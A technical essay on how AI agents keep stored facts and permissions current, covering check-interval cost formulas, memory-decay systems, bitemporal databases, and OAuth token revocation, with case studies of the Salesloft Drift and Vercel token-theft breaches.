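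Both rows treat all items as equally important, but some of an agent's facts matter more than others. An agent should not stop checking a bank balance just because it changes often. It should look up the balance each time it needs it, since a copy is hardly worth keeping.

### What a check is worth

The best interval between checks depends on what a check costs and what staleness costs. If λT is small, a copy is outdated for a share of about λT/2 of the time, because a change occurs in a share λT of the intervals and goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. If a check costs c and each day of staleness costs L, the total cost per day is:

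c/T + LλT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives T = √(2c/(λL)).

Suppose, with invented prices, that a check costs $0.01, the fact changes once every 30 days, and each day of staleness costs $60. The best interval between checks is 0.1 day, or 2.4 hours. Checks and staleness then cost 10 cents a day each, for a total of 20 cents, compared with $1.01 for an agent that checks once a day. Because of the square root, a rough estimate of λ is often good enough. If the fact changes four times as often as the agent's designer assumed, the interval is twice as long as it should be, but the total cost is only 25% above the minimum.

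The formula is based on losses that build up day by day, as they might when a shop displays an outdated price, so it fails when the harm comes from a single act. A deployment under a revoked approval can do all its harm at once, and the next scheduled check won't undo it. Suppose a wrong deployment costs $10,000 and approvals end once every 30 days on average. With a check every 0.1 day, the chance that the approval has ended when the agent acts is about 1 in 600, so the expected loss is about $17 per deployment. An extra check immediately before deploying costs one cent and removes nearly all of that loss. At these prices, the extra check is worth making whenever the chance of a stale approval exceeds one in a million.

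Checking a grant on use also adds no overhead while the grant is idle. It leaves a short gap between the last check and the commit, but the service can close that gap, for example with a reservation that expires.

*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) tested a way of estimating the value of checking a stored fact, where each check uses up an action the agent could have spent on its task. The software estimates the probability q that each fact is outdated. If the agent currently uses the fact, a check is worth q times the loss from using it wrongly. If the software is withholding the fact as suspect, a check is worth (1 − q) times the benefit of restoring it. A check is therefore worth little when the software is nearly certain that a fact in use is current or that a withheld fact is outdated, so the software mostly checks facts that are in doubt. When the agent uses a fact in its ordinary work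 and sees the outcome, that counts as a check but takes no extra action.

The test ran a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, for 2,000 steps in a simulated world. The agent started with 26 true notes, and then paths closed and settings changed without warning. When it never checked its notes, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on notes that were still true, and on 6.3% of those that relied on outdated ones. The table shows its success rate over all the steps that the notes could affect, when at most 12 of every 100 actions could be checks.

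| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| Perfect detection of outdated notes, which the software withholds without replacing | 53.8% |
| Checks on a fixed timetable | 61.4% |
| Checks as early as the budget allows | 61.9% |
| Priced checks | 71.9% |

In the second row, the software had access to the true status of every note, yet withholding the outdated ones barely helped, because the agent still lacked the correct information. An expiry time on a fact has the same limitation. It can stop the agent from relying on an old address, but the agent then has to find the new one.

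### Unknown rates and bursts

Setting a timetable requires knowing how fast facts change, and nobody has measured that for most of what an agent stores. In a second simulated world, Wu and colleagues based the timetable on published estimates of how long different kinds of facts last. The agent succeeded 68.3% of the time when the world changed at about the assumed rates, but 46.7% when the rates were different. With priced checks, it succeeded between 66.5% and 69.7% of the time over a tenfold range of rates. Priced checks still depend on good estimates of doubt. Replacing the calibrated estimates with uncalibrated ones lowered success by 13 percentage points, more than removing any other part of the method did.

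Past changes can show how quickly different kinds of information go out of date. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, took 11,157 pieces of information from old revisions of 107 Wikipedia articles and measured how long each lasted before a substantially different version replaced it. The median was 43 days for an article's opening sentence and about 20 years for its categories. Many of the changed opening sentences were probably just reworded, so 43 days is a doubtful guide to how long the underlying facts lasted.

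Karhade also found that the longer a piece of information had lasted, the less likely it was to change soon. This held for every group of Wikipedia content that changed at all, and for nine of ten groups in simulated patient records. The finding conflicts with the freshness formula, which assumes a constant λ. Part of the effect may come from mixing facts that change at different constant rates, since the fast ones tend to change early and the facts that remain are mostly slow ones. Either way, an agent could start with frequent checks and lengthen the interval each time it finds no change.

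Changes that come in bursts also break the Poisson assumption. If someone edits a configuration file ten times in one afternoon and then leaves it alone for 300 days, its average rate is one change every 30 days, and the formula predicts that monthly checks keep a copy correct 63% of the time. The copy would actually be correct about 95% of the time, because the ten edits cause one stale period of about 15 days. But that period comes just after the edits, when people may well be asking the agent to work on that file. One observed change is therefore a good reason to check again soon.

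Revocations also come in bursts, as they did after the GoDaddy breach. The average window of T/2 then understates the risk, because many stale grants are open to misuse at once.

### Lifetimes in agents' caches and memories

Developers of agents have started to assign lifetimes to what an agent stores, but they have mostly tested whether this makes agents faster or better at answering questions. Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCaching*, store the results of tool calls so that an agent can reuse them. A language model sorts each call into a type with a suggested time-to-live:

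- zero for commands, such as sending a message
- 60 seconds for real-time data
- 300 seconds for the results of computations
- 3,600 seconds for static knowledge

A fixed rule then excludes commands and anything with a lifetime of 60 seconds or less from the cache. The model chose the right lifetime for 92% of the 50 calls that the researchers had labelled by hand. The cache cut delays by up to 34%, but Zhai and colleagues did not measure how often it returned an outdated answer. The model's errors could matter for permissions, because a call that checks whether an approval still stands only reads information. If the model mistook the answer for static knowledge, the rule would allow the system to cache it for an hour.

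For memories, the usual design is gradual decay instead of a fixed expiry time. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running persistent agents, halves its confidence in a fact every 30 days by default. It calculates the reduced confidence when the agent reads the fact, without changing the stored value. The reported checks cover the formula's mathematics, for example that confidence falls steadily with age. With a single half-life, confidence in a user's date of birth falls as fast as confidence in their hotel room number. When Karhade ranked simulated facts for 200 queries, the ranking score was 0.274 with no decay, 0.015 with one decay rate for all facts, and 0.260 with rates learned separately for different kinds of facts.

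*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts personal facts into eleven categories, with half-lives from 4 days for logistics to 19 days for identity. The half-lives are weights for ranking memories. They can't be estimates of how long the facts stay true, since few people change employer every few weeks. For ten of the eleven categories, making the half-life four times longer or shorter hardly affected which memories the system retrieved. The system also has explicit rules for when a fact stops being valid. A new value replaces an old one, a flight drops out once it has departed, and a plan the user has cancelled no longer counts.

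Mullick and Tüzün tested the system with 516 questions about 40 invented people, whose conversations covered 18 simulated months. In one version, removing the category-specific decay lowered the pass rate from 73% to 66%. But a simpler system that kept the explicit rules and dropped everything based on categories was about as accurate as the full one, though it made up answers to 24% of questions, compared with 12% for the full system. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers had designed both the test and the system.

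On a benchmark that others built, the full system answered 131 of 280 questions correctly, and a version with all these mechanisms switched off answered 135. Most of the losses on questions about updated facts occurred because the software wrongly treated separate facts as versions of the same fact and retired the current one.

*Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) provides still weaker evidence for decay. Its system is modelled on scrub jays, which retrieve stored worms before they rot, and sets each memory's decay rate by its type. On 1,320 questions, the system judged whether memories were outdated with 82.3% accuracy both with and without decay, while a random control scored 84.1%. The paper's main claim is that decay helps at delays for which the researchers hadn't calibrated the system. But their measure adds the accuracy at two neighbouring delays and subtracts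 twice the accuracy at the delay between them, so the system's positive score means it was about five points less accurate at the middle delay than at its neighbours on average.

In the same test, Bhandari and colleagues also gave a language model the retrieved memories with their ages and told it how quickly different types of memory go out of date. This much simpler method got both the answer and the memory's status right 67.2% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the system with decay. The comparison is uneven, because the system with decay returned a stored memory as its answer without using a language model. Still, the result suggests that designers should show the model a memory's date and not just use the date for ranking.

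Models seem to respond to dates when they can see them. In a test in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026), three models could either act on a dated note or first ask the user to confirm it. Each model acted on all 30 notes written the same day and asked for confirmation of all 30 whose stated end had passed. Notes with no stated end are harder to judge. Their type may be a poor guide to how long they stay true, because the same kind of information can last for years for one user and pass quickly for another, as *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) points out.

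A date can't show whether there has been a later decision or correction either. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) constructs a case in which an agent inherits a one-line memory and can make a limited number of requests to check its sources. The memory reads the same whether or not a newer record has replaced the one it came from. A single request to the archive returns both records, so the agent misses the correction only if it doesn't make that request.

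## Temporal databases: recording when a fact holds and when it was learned

If a stored memory has only one date, a reader can't tell whether the fact became true on that date or the agent learned it then. Database researchers distinguish a fact's valid time, the period in which it holds in the world, from its transaction time, the period in which the database lists it as current. The PGCon slides *Temporal Databases* (2019) sum these up as "history of the thing" and "history of the database". Users can correct valid time when they learn more, but the database sets transaction time from its own clock, and nobody may edit it afterwards.

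### A signature on 5 March

Suppose a company authorises an employee, Dana, to sign contracts from 1 January 2026, and an AI agent signs routine contracts on her authority. Her authority ends on 1 March, but nobody enters this in the company's register until 10 March. On 5 March the agent checks the register, which still lists Dana as authorised, and signs a contract.

Until 10 March the register has one row for her:

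| Row | Fact | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana may sign | 1 January | open | 1 January | – |

A clerk enters the end date on 10 March. The database keeps the old row, records when that row stopped being current, and adds a corrected row. "Valid to" is the first day the fact no longer holds.

| Row | Fact | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded | Replaced |
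|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana may sign | 1 January | open | 1 January | 10 March |
| 2 | Dana may sign | 1 January | 1 March | 10 March | – |

A query now needs two dates, the day in question and the day whose records the database should use. The database selects the rows that were current on the second date and checks whether any of them covers the first.

| Question, asked after 10 March | Row used | Answer |
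|---|---|---|
| Could Dana sign on 1 March? | 2 | No |
| What did we believe on 1 March? | 1 | She could |
| Could Dana sign on 5 March? | 2 | No |
| What did we believe on 5 March? | 1 | She could |

The register would get half of these wrong if it recorded only one kind of time. If it kept only valid time, the clerk would change the end date to 1 March, and the agent would appear to have ignored the register when it signed. If it kept only transaction time, Dana's row would run from 1 January to 10 March, and the signature would look authorised.

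Comparing the end date with the date someone recorded it also shows how an authority ended. If the expiry was fixed in advance, the end date is later than the recording date. If someone recorded a revocation at once, the two dates are the same. If the end date is earlier than the recording date, the register was wrong in between, as it was for nine days in Dana's case.

### Blame and repair

The two rows show that a lookup on 5 March would have returned "yes", so the agent did not ignore a recorded revocation. Showing that the agent actually did this lookup would require a log of its queries.

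The two dates also don't show who caused the delay. Dana's manager may have announced the decision on 1 March, and the clerk then took nine days to enter it. Or the manager may have decided on 10 March and backdated the end, so nobody could have known about it on 5 March. Telling these cases apart requires a third date, when the decision was made or announced.

The rows are more useful for repair. They show that the company has to review everything the agent signed on Dana's authority from 1 March until the agent stopped relying on row 1, but not earlier contracts. Whether the contract of 5 March still binds the company is a legal question that the rows can't settle. To find what others have since done in reliance on that contract, the company needs links between facts, which the section on dependency records covers.

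Dana's case also shows that checking a grant just before using it is not enough if the register is out of date, as it was when the agent checked.

### Period tables in SQL

SQL, the standard database language, has supported both kinds of time since its 2011 edition. The standard's terms are "application time" for valid time and "system time" for transaction time. According to a University of Arizona page on temporal databases, the standard's "application-time period tables" record valid time and its "system-versioned tables" record transaction time.

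A designer declares a period by naming two date columns as its start and end. According to Illuminated Computing's *Survey of SQL:2011 Temporal Features* (2019), the period can have any name except SYSTEM_TIME, which is reserved for system versioning. In a system-versioned table, the database fills in the dates. SAP's *Working with Temporal Tables* explains that every change adds a new version and that nobody can alter a version's dates later. A table with both kinds of period, such as Dana's register, is called bitemporal.

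jOOQ's *Temporal tables* lists DB2, MariaDB, Oracle and SQL Server among the databases that support at least one of the two kinds, and SAP HANA supports both. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has added support more slowly. Yıldırım Jelínek, in *PostgreSQL as a temporal database*, describes two rules that version 18 can enforce. One rejects overlapping periods for the same key, so the register could not list two different signing limits for Dana on the same day. The other requires a row's period to fall within the period of whatever it refers to. A company could use it to stop an agent's delegated right from outlasting Dana's own authority.

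Version 19 was meant to add a command, FOR PORTION OF, that changes a fact for part of its period and splits the row automatically. The developers withdrew it on 15 September 2026, and version 19 came out without it on 19 November. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) reproduces the fault with a racing driver's contract that runs from 2007 to 2013:

1. One user changes the driver's team for 2007 to 2010.
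2. Before that change is final, a second user tries to change the team for 2011, and the database makes the second command wait.
3. The first change goes through. The original row now covers only 2007 to 2010, and a new row holds the rest of the contract.
4. The second command resumes but can't see the new row, which didn't exist when the command began. It changes nothing and reports zero updated rows, without an error.

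If the second user had been revoking a permission, the permission would have stayed in force, and only someone who read the row count would have noticed. The fault occurs at PostgreSQL's default setting for handling simultaneous changes. Paul Jungwirth, who developed the command, had already reported "a lot of lost updates/deletes" at that setting to pgsql-hackers, the developers' mailing list. The documentation described locking the affected rows first as a workaround, and another developer suggested raising an error so that the program would try again. Peter Eisentraut, who withdrew the command, did not find it "a convincing feature with that limitation" and thought the last week before a beta release was too late to explore alternatives. Releasebot's *Postgresql Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the project's notice of the withdrawal.

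### What an open end date means

Until 10 March, Dana's row had no end date. This could mean her authority was still valid, nobody had reported its end, or nobody had checked since January. Clifford, Dyreson and colleagues showed that the usual ways of storing an open end make such cases hard to tell apart (*On the Semantics of “Now” in Databases*, 1997).

One way to handle an unknown end date is to enter a date in the far future, called "forever". In SQL the latest possible date is about 8,000 years away. SQL:2011 periods push designers towards this because, as Illuminated Computing notes, neither column of a period may be empty. The register would then record that Dana may sign for thousands of years, which nobody believes. When the real end date becomes known, it contradicts the stored date rather than refining it.

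The other way is to store a variable, "now", which takes the current date whenever someone runs a query. Clifford and colleagues use the example of Jane, an assistant professor from 1 June until "now". A query run on 9 July for the staff on 10 July leaves her out, because her row then ends on 9 July. The query "Is Jane employed on July 11?" returns "no" on 10 July and "yes" on 12 July, although nobody has changed the database. They reserve the term "until changed" for transaction time, where an open end means only that nobody has replaced the row.

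"Now" also depends on the punctuality assumption, that people record each change no later than the moment it takes effect. This assumption often fails. If a university records changes up to three days late, a promotion on 8 July may not appear until 11 July, so the database is reliable only up to three days ago.

Their solution is to divide the period of a fact into a definite part and a possible part. Suppose that changes reach the database at most d days late and that the fact can't outlast some date L, such as Jane's compulsory retirement. While no end is on record, the fact is:

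- definitely true from its start until today − d, or until L if that is earlier
- possibly true from then until L

The definite part grows by a day each day without anyone updating the row. Once the real end date is known, it narrows the possible part without contradicting anything.

Suppose Dana's company allows ten days for entering changes, and all signing authorities lapse at the end of the year. On 5 March, her open row then establishes her authority only up to 23 February. The register could show only that she possibly had authority on the day of the signature.

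If d is greater than zero, today always falls in the possible part, so the register alone can never establish that an agent may act now. For permissions, a company can get around this by ruling that a revocation takes effect only when it is in the register. The punctuality assumption then holds by definition and the signature of 5 March is authorised, but the company has to accept nine more days of an authority it no longer wanted. A company can't make the same rule for facts about the world, such as the closing of a supplier's bank account, because the date the account closes doesn't depend on when the register records the closure.

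The method also needs a known limit on the delay. If nobody is responsible for updating a fact, there is no d to subtract, and an open end date is almost no evidence that the fact still holds.

### Zep: two kinds of time in an agent's memory

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, applied this approach to the memory of AI agents. Zep, their company's product, turns conversations into a graph in which the points are people and things and each fact is a link between two of them. It also keeps the original messages, so a developer can trace a fact back to its source. Each fact has four timestamps:

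| Timestamp | Meaning | For Dana's authority, if all goes well |
|---|---|---|
| valid | when the fact became true | 1 January |
| invalid | when it stopped being true | 1 March |
| created | when Zep added it | 1 January |
| expired | when Zep marked it as ended | 10 March |

"Expired" is used differently here from elsewhere in this field: it gives the time of Zep's own update, whatever caused the fact to end.

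When a message arrives, a language model extracts facts from it, along with any dates given for them. It uses the time of the message to convert phrases such as "two weeks ago" into dates. It then compares each new fact with related facts already in the graph. If it finds a contradiction between facts whose periods overlap, Zep sets the old fact's "invalid" time to the new fact's "valid" time and keeps the old fact in the graph as history. Zep gives priority to whichever fact it received later, so importing an old email after a newer one might mark the wrong fact as no longer valid.

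Suppose someone writes on 10 March that Omar took over Dana's signing authority on 1 March. If the model detects that this ends Dana's authority, Zep stores the dates in the table. But suppose the message is "Dana doesn't sign contracts any more", with no date. The model is instructed to use the message's date for a present-tense fact, so Zep would probably end Dana's authority on 10 March, and the signature of 5 March would look valid.

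The instructions also prohibit the model from inferring dates from related events. This guards against invented dates, but a message that Dana left the company on 1 March gives no explicit end date for her signing authority, so the comparison step would have to connect her departure to that authority. The section on the STALE benchmark gives Zep's score on such implicit changes.

If the company later learned that Dana's authority had ended on 3 March and someone edited the "invalid" time, the graph would no longer show that the company had previously believed it ended on 1 March. A system-versioned table would keep the 1 March date in a separate row.

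### What the tests of Zep measured

Rasmussen and colleagues ran their tests between December 2024 and January 2025, on models that are now old. On 500 short conversations, Zep answered 94.8% of questions correctly, compared with 93.4% for MemGPT, an earlier memory system. But a model that read the whole conversation scored 94.4%. Each conversation had only 60 messages, and Rasmussen and colleagues considered the test inadequate.

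They also used LongMemEval, a benchmark whose conversations averaged about 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The table compares Zep with giving the model the full conversation.

| Model and questions | Full conversation | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 60.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o, updated facts | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, all questions | 55.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, updated facts | 76.9% | 74.4% |

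The paper's abstract gives the gain as "up to 18.5%" relative to the baseline, which is 11 percentage points. Zep also cut the text given to the model to about 1,600 tokens and reduced GPT-4o's response time from 28.9 seconds to 2.6.

On the questions about updated facts, which are the closest to staleness, Zep helped the stronger model and slightly hurt the weaker one. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that weaker models may need help understanding the dates. They didn't test Zep without its timestamps, so the overall gain may come more from giving the model less text than from recording when facts held.

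*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories. This criticism fits Zep's 2025 design, which searched by wording, meaning and position in the graph. Dates appeared only in the text that Zep then gave the model, so a search could return an ended fact alongside its replacement, and the model had to compare their dates. Zep's current product page describes filtering by date, with a query about the present returning only facts that have no end date.

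That page also lists a different set of timestamps: valid from, valid to, observed and recorded. "Observed" is when the source stated the fact, the date missing from Dana's register. With it, a reader could tell whether the manager announced the decision on 1 March and the clerk was slow to record it, or the manager announced it only on 10 March. On the page, an open end means "still current", though "not known to have ended" would be more accurate for a fact that nobody has mentioned for a year. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a later memory system, likewise stores when an event happened, when the system took it in, and the period in which each fact holds.

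### A minimal record for one fact

All these designs can store an end date once someone knows it, but none provides a way to discover it. Better columns would not have helped the agent learn, between 1 and 10 March, that Dana's authority had ended. A record can still show how reliable an open end date is, and six fields are enough for that. The table shows Dana's record on 5 March, just after the agent's lookup.

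| Field | Dana's record | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Dana may sign contracts | any ordinary database |
| Source | the company's register | the links to original messages in Rasmussen and colleagues |
| Valid from | 1 January | application time in SQL:2011; "valid" in Zep |
| Valid to | open | application time in SQL:2011; "invalid" in Zep |
| Recorded at | 1 January | system time in SQL:2011; "created" in Zep |
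| Last checked | 5 March | an addition, based on the definite period in Clifford and colleagues |

A correction should add a new record and leave the old one unchanged. The new record's "recorded at" time shows when the old one stopped being current, so records don't need a "replaced" field. If a fact turns out never to have been true, a new record should mark it as withdrawn.

"Last checked" is the only field that changes while the fact stays the same, so the agent's software has to log checks that find nothing new. If it is empty, nobody has checked the fact since the agent stored it. If it holds a date, the source still supported the fact on that date, and the fact isn't known to have ended since.

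A recent check can still miss a change that hasn't yet reached its source. If the company may take ten days to update its register, a lookup on 5 March establishes Dana's authority only up to 23 February, and repeating the lookup an hour later adds almost nothing. For a large contract, the agent should ask Dana's manager.

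## Access tokens: two breaches and the ways to cancel a token

When an agent acts for Dana on an outside service, the service can't look her up in her company's register, so the agent has to prove it has permission. Many online services handle this with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to their account without giving it their password.

Suppose Dana connects an agent to her work email. The agent sends her to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens for the email service. She signs in, reads a list of the permissions the agent wants, known as scopes, and clicks "Allow". The authorization server then gives the agent two strings. The agent attaches the first, the access token, to every request it makes to the email service. When the access token expires, the agent sends the second, the refresh token, to the authorization server and receives a new access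 token. In Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system for organisations, an access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes and a refresh token lasts 14 days or more (Mohammad, 2024, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*).

Dana clicks "Allow" once, and the software then renews its own access, so the connection keeps working long after she has forgotten it. It can keep working even after she changes her password, and Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that companies rarely review such connections once someone has approved them. The authorization server can refuse any renewal, but it has a reason to do so only if someone has revoked the permission, closed Dana's account or changed a policy. Otherwise it keeps renewing access under a forgotten permission, much as the forgotten script keeps renewing a certificate after the domain has been sold.

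An access token normally works for anyone who has it, and so does a refresh token unless the issuer ties it to a particular program or device. One premise of Dana's approval is therefore that only her agent has the tokens. If someone steals them, that premise is no longer true, but the tokens still work and Dana notices nothing. This happened to many users at once in two recent breaches.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025

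Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens for the services that customers had connected to Drift, such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

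The dates below come from Salesloft's notices in the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*, from Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, and from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Not published | Customers connect Drift to their accounts, and Salesforce and Google issue the tokens |
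| March to June | The intruder has access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code |
| Not published, but by 8 August | The intruder enters Drift's cloud environment and takes the tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder uses tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder uses other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft detects the problem and, with Salesforce, revokes all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
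| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens and reports that it has revoked them |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, having cancelled all affected OAuth tokens |

At Cloudflare the intruder first logged in on the evening of 12 August. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up the limits on requests. On 17 August they switched to a different server, exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare reconstructed the job from other logs.

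The intruder mainly wanted more credentials. Customers sometimes paste keys and passwords into support cases. Larsen and colleagues saw the intruder search the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all.

### Vercel, 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. On 19 April 2026, Vercel (2026) disclosed that an intruder had reached its internal systems through an AI product made by Context.ai. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). The product was an office suite in which AI agents built documents and could act in the user's other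 applications.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context.ai launches the office suite |
| Not published, June 2025 to March 2026 | The Vercel employee approves the connection, and Google issues the token |
| About February 2026 | Malware infects the computer of a Context.ai employee |
| By March 2026 | The intruder enters Context.ai's cloud environment and probably takes users' tokens |
| March 2026 | Context.ai finds the intrusion, stops it and shuts the product down |
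| Not published | The intruder uses the token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace |
| 19 April 2026 | Vercel discloses the breach, and Context.ai announces that tokens were probably stolen |
| Not published | The token is revoked |
| 16 October 2026 | Vercel closes the incident |

The intruder took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then reached Vercel's internal systems. There they decrypted some customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often store keys and passwords. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back, but the intruder obtained variables that were not marked this way. Trend Micro points out that variables were not marked as sensitive by default.

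Trend Micro dates the infection to February, based on other firms' reports. It also dates the use of the token to March 2026 and cites both companies for this, but neither has published a date. Trend Micro had earlier traced the intrusion back to June 2024, and corrected this on 21 April. There may have been a warning before the disclosure. A Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had told him on 10 April that one of his API keys had leaked. He said the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

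### What would have limited the damage

Shorter access tokens would probably have made little difference to either breach. The Drift intruder also had refresh tokens and could presumably use them to get new access tokens, just as Drift did. Cloudflare's data was taken in just over three minutes, which is less than the lifetime of almost any access token.

An end date on the approval itself would have helped more, by removing connections that nobody used any longer. If Google had cancelled every connection after 90 days unless the user approved it again, the intruder could have used the Vercel employee's token only if the employee had signed up or renewed the approval in the previous 90 days. Companies that relied on Drift every day would have kept renewing it and still lost their data. Secureworks, a security company owned by Sophos, escaped the thefts because it had shut down Drift and everything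 connected to it four months earlier, in April 2025 (Sophos, 2025).

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage without anyone having to notice the theft. Sophos used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that one mailbox was exposed because it was connected to Drift. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but Drift's token could also read the text of old support cases. A token that could only create new cases would have prevented the export, though Cloudflare doesn't say whether Drift could have worked with one.

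Customers could also have set Salesforce to accept Drift's tokens only from certain network addresses. According to Clari/Salesloft, all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses. Restricting the tokens to that list would have blocked the intruder's connections, which came from other addresses, including a rented server and the anonymising network Tor. But the intruder had also been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have found a way to send requests from there.

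In Vercel's case, "Allow All" was clearly too broad, and Context.ai says Vercel's settings let an employee grant it. But neither company has explained how the intruder went from having the token to controlling the whole Google account, so it's hard to say which permissions Vercel would have had to block.

Even a system that delivered revocations within a second would not have protected any data, because Salesloft detected the problem too late. It revoked the Salesforce tokens on the day of detection, but that was two days after their last known use and three days after the export from Cloudflare. Salesloft also revoked too few tokens at first. It believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected, so the stolen email tokens remained valid for about eight more days. Their only known use was on 9 August, so the delay may have done no harm.

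Context.ai had a good opportunity to revoke its users' tokens in March, when it shut the product down and nobody needed them any more. Shutting down the servers did not cancel the tokens, because Google issued them and decides whether to accept them. Context.ai doesn't say whether it asked Google to cancel them. Cancelling them then would have protected Vercel only if the intruder used the token later, and the date of that use hasn't been published.

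Revoking a token also doesn't undo what someone has already obtained with it. The 104 Cloudflare tokens would have kept working after 20 August if Cloudflare hadn't replaced them. Vercel warned its customers that deleting a project or their whole account would not make them safe, because the stolen keys gave access to other companies' systems. The section on delegated and queued work covers the similar problem of work that an agent has already started.

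After the Drift breach, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, although nobody had found signs of misuse in it. Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would keep working with the data they had last copied from Salesforce. One of these agents, which summarizes sales deals, had no newer information until the connection was restored. Without permission to read the Salesforce records, the agents also could not notice that their copies were out of date.

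### Getting a revocation to the service

An administrator normally revokes a permission at the authorization server. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that the type of token determines whether the revocation reaches the service that accepts the token. A reference token is a string that means nothing by itself, so the service has to look up the token's permissions at the authorization server. A self-contained token includes its permissions and end date and carries the authorization server's signature, so the service can check it without contacting that server. Entra ID issues self-contained tokens, so a thief's access token may keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the stolen account and revokes its refresh tokens.

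There are four main ways to shorten this time:

| Method | Staleness window after a revocation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetimes | Until the token expires, which is half its lifetime on average | More renewals, and lost access if the authorization server is down |
| Revocation requests (RFC 7009) | None at the authorization server, but until expiry at a service that checks tokens by itself | One request for each token cancelled |
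| Asking at each use (RFC 7662) | Almost none | An extra request for every call, and dependence on the authorization server |
| Pushed signals (Shared Signals Framework and CAEP) | Seconds to minutes, if the signal arrives | Every service has to receive signals and act on them |

Short access token lifetimes cut off access only if the authorization server refuses the next renewal, so someone must also revoke the refresh token. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

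RFC 7009 is an internet standard that lets a program ask the authorization server to cancel a token. An agent could use it at the end of a job to give up permissions it no longer needs, and Context.ai could have used it when it closed its product, if the issuer supported it. But the request goes only to the authorization server, so a service that accepts self-contained tokens gets no notice of the cancellation.

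RFC 7662 defines token introspection, in which the service queries the authorization server to check whether a token is still active. It resembles the OCSP checks that browsers gave up, but a thief who has only the token can't block the query, because it travels between the service and the authorization server. The service still needs a rule for when no answer comes. It can also cache answers to save time, but a revoked token then keeps working until the cached answer expires. Entra ID supports neither standard. ERNW reports that Microsoft considers an extra introspection request for every call too much overhead at its scale.

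A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force also proposed revocation lists for tokens, like those for certificates, but it expired without becoming a standard.

With pushed signals, the authorization server sends a message to the services as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in, has published the Shared Signals Framework for exchanging such messages. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes that should affect a user's access while they are signed in. A service can also send messages to the authorization server, for example to report that a user has moved to a different network.

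### Microsoft's longer tokens

Microsoft uses a system based on CAEP, called continuous access evaluation (CAE), which has been generally available since January 2022. After a revocation it works like this:

1. An administrator revokes all of a user's refresh tokens.
2. Entra ID sends a message about the revocation to the services that take part.
3. A program acting for the user presents an access token that hasn't expired.
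4. The service finds the revocation on record and refuses the request. Its reply tells the program to stop using the stored token.
5. The program goes back to Entra ID, which asks the user to sign in again.

An agent working overnight would stop at the last step because nobody is there to sign in. CAE also reacts when someone deletes or disables the account, changes the password or turns on multifactor authentication, and when Microsoft's software rates the user as high risk.

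Because CAE tokens can be revoked before they expire, Microsoft lets them last up to 28 hours instead of the default one hour. Programs then depend less on frequent renewals, which Microsoft says makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture".

That holds only if the signals arrive. Microsoft aims for nearly immediate cancellation but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. In September 2026 ERNW, a German security company, published tests of four services with eight kinds of event. It repeated each test three times, trying the token every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, which handles email, often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Microsoft Graph, the common interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event.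 Three trials are too few for precise figures, but all these delays are much shorter than an hour.

Changes of network location took effect immediately in every test. The service already has a copy of the location rule and can check the address each request comes from, so it doesn't have to wait for a message. This check also doesn't depend on anyone discovering a theft.

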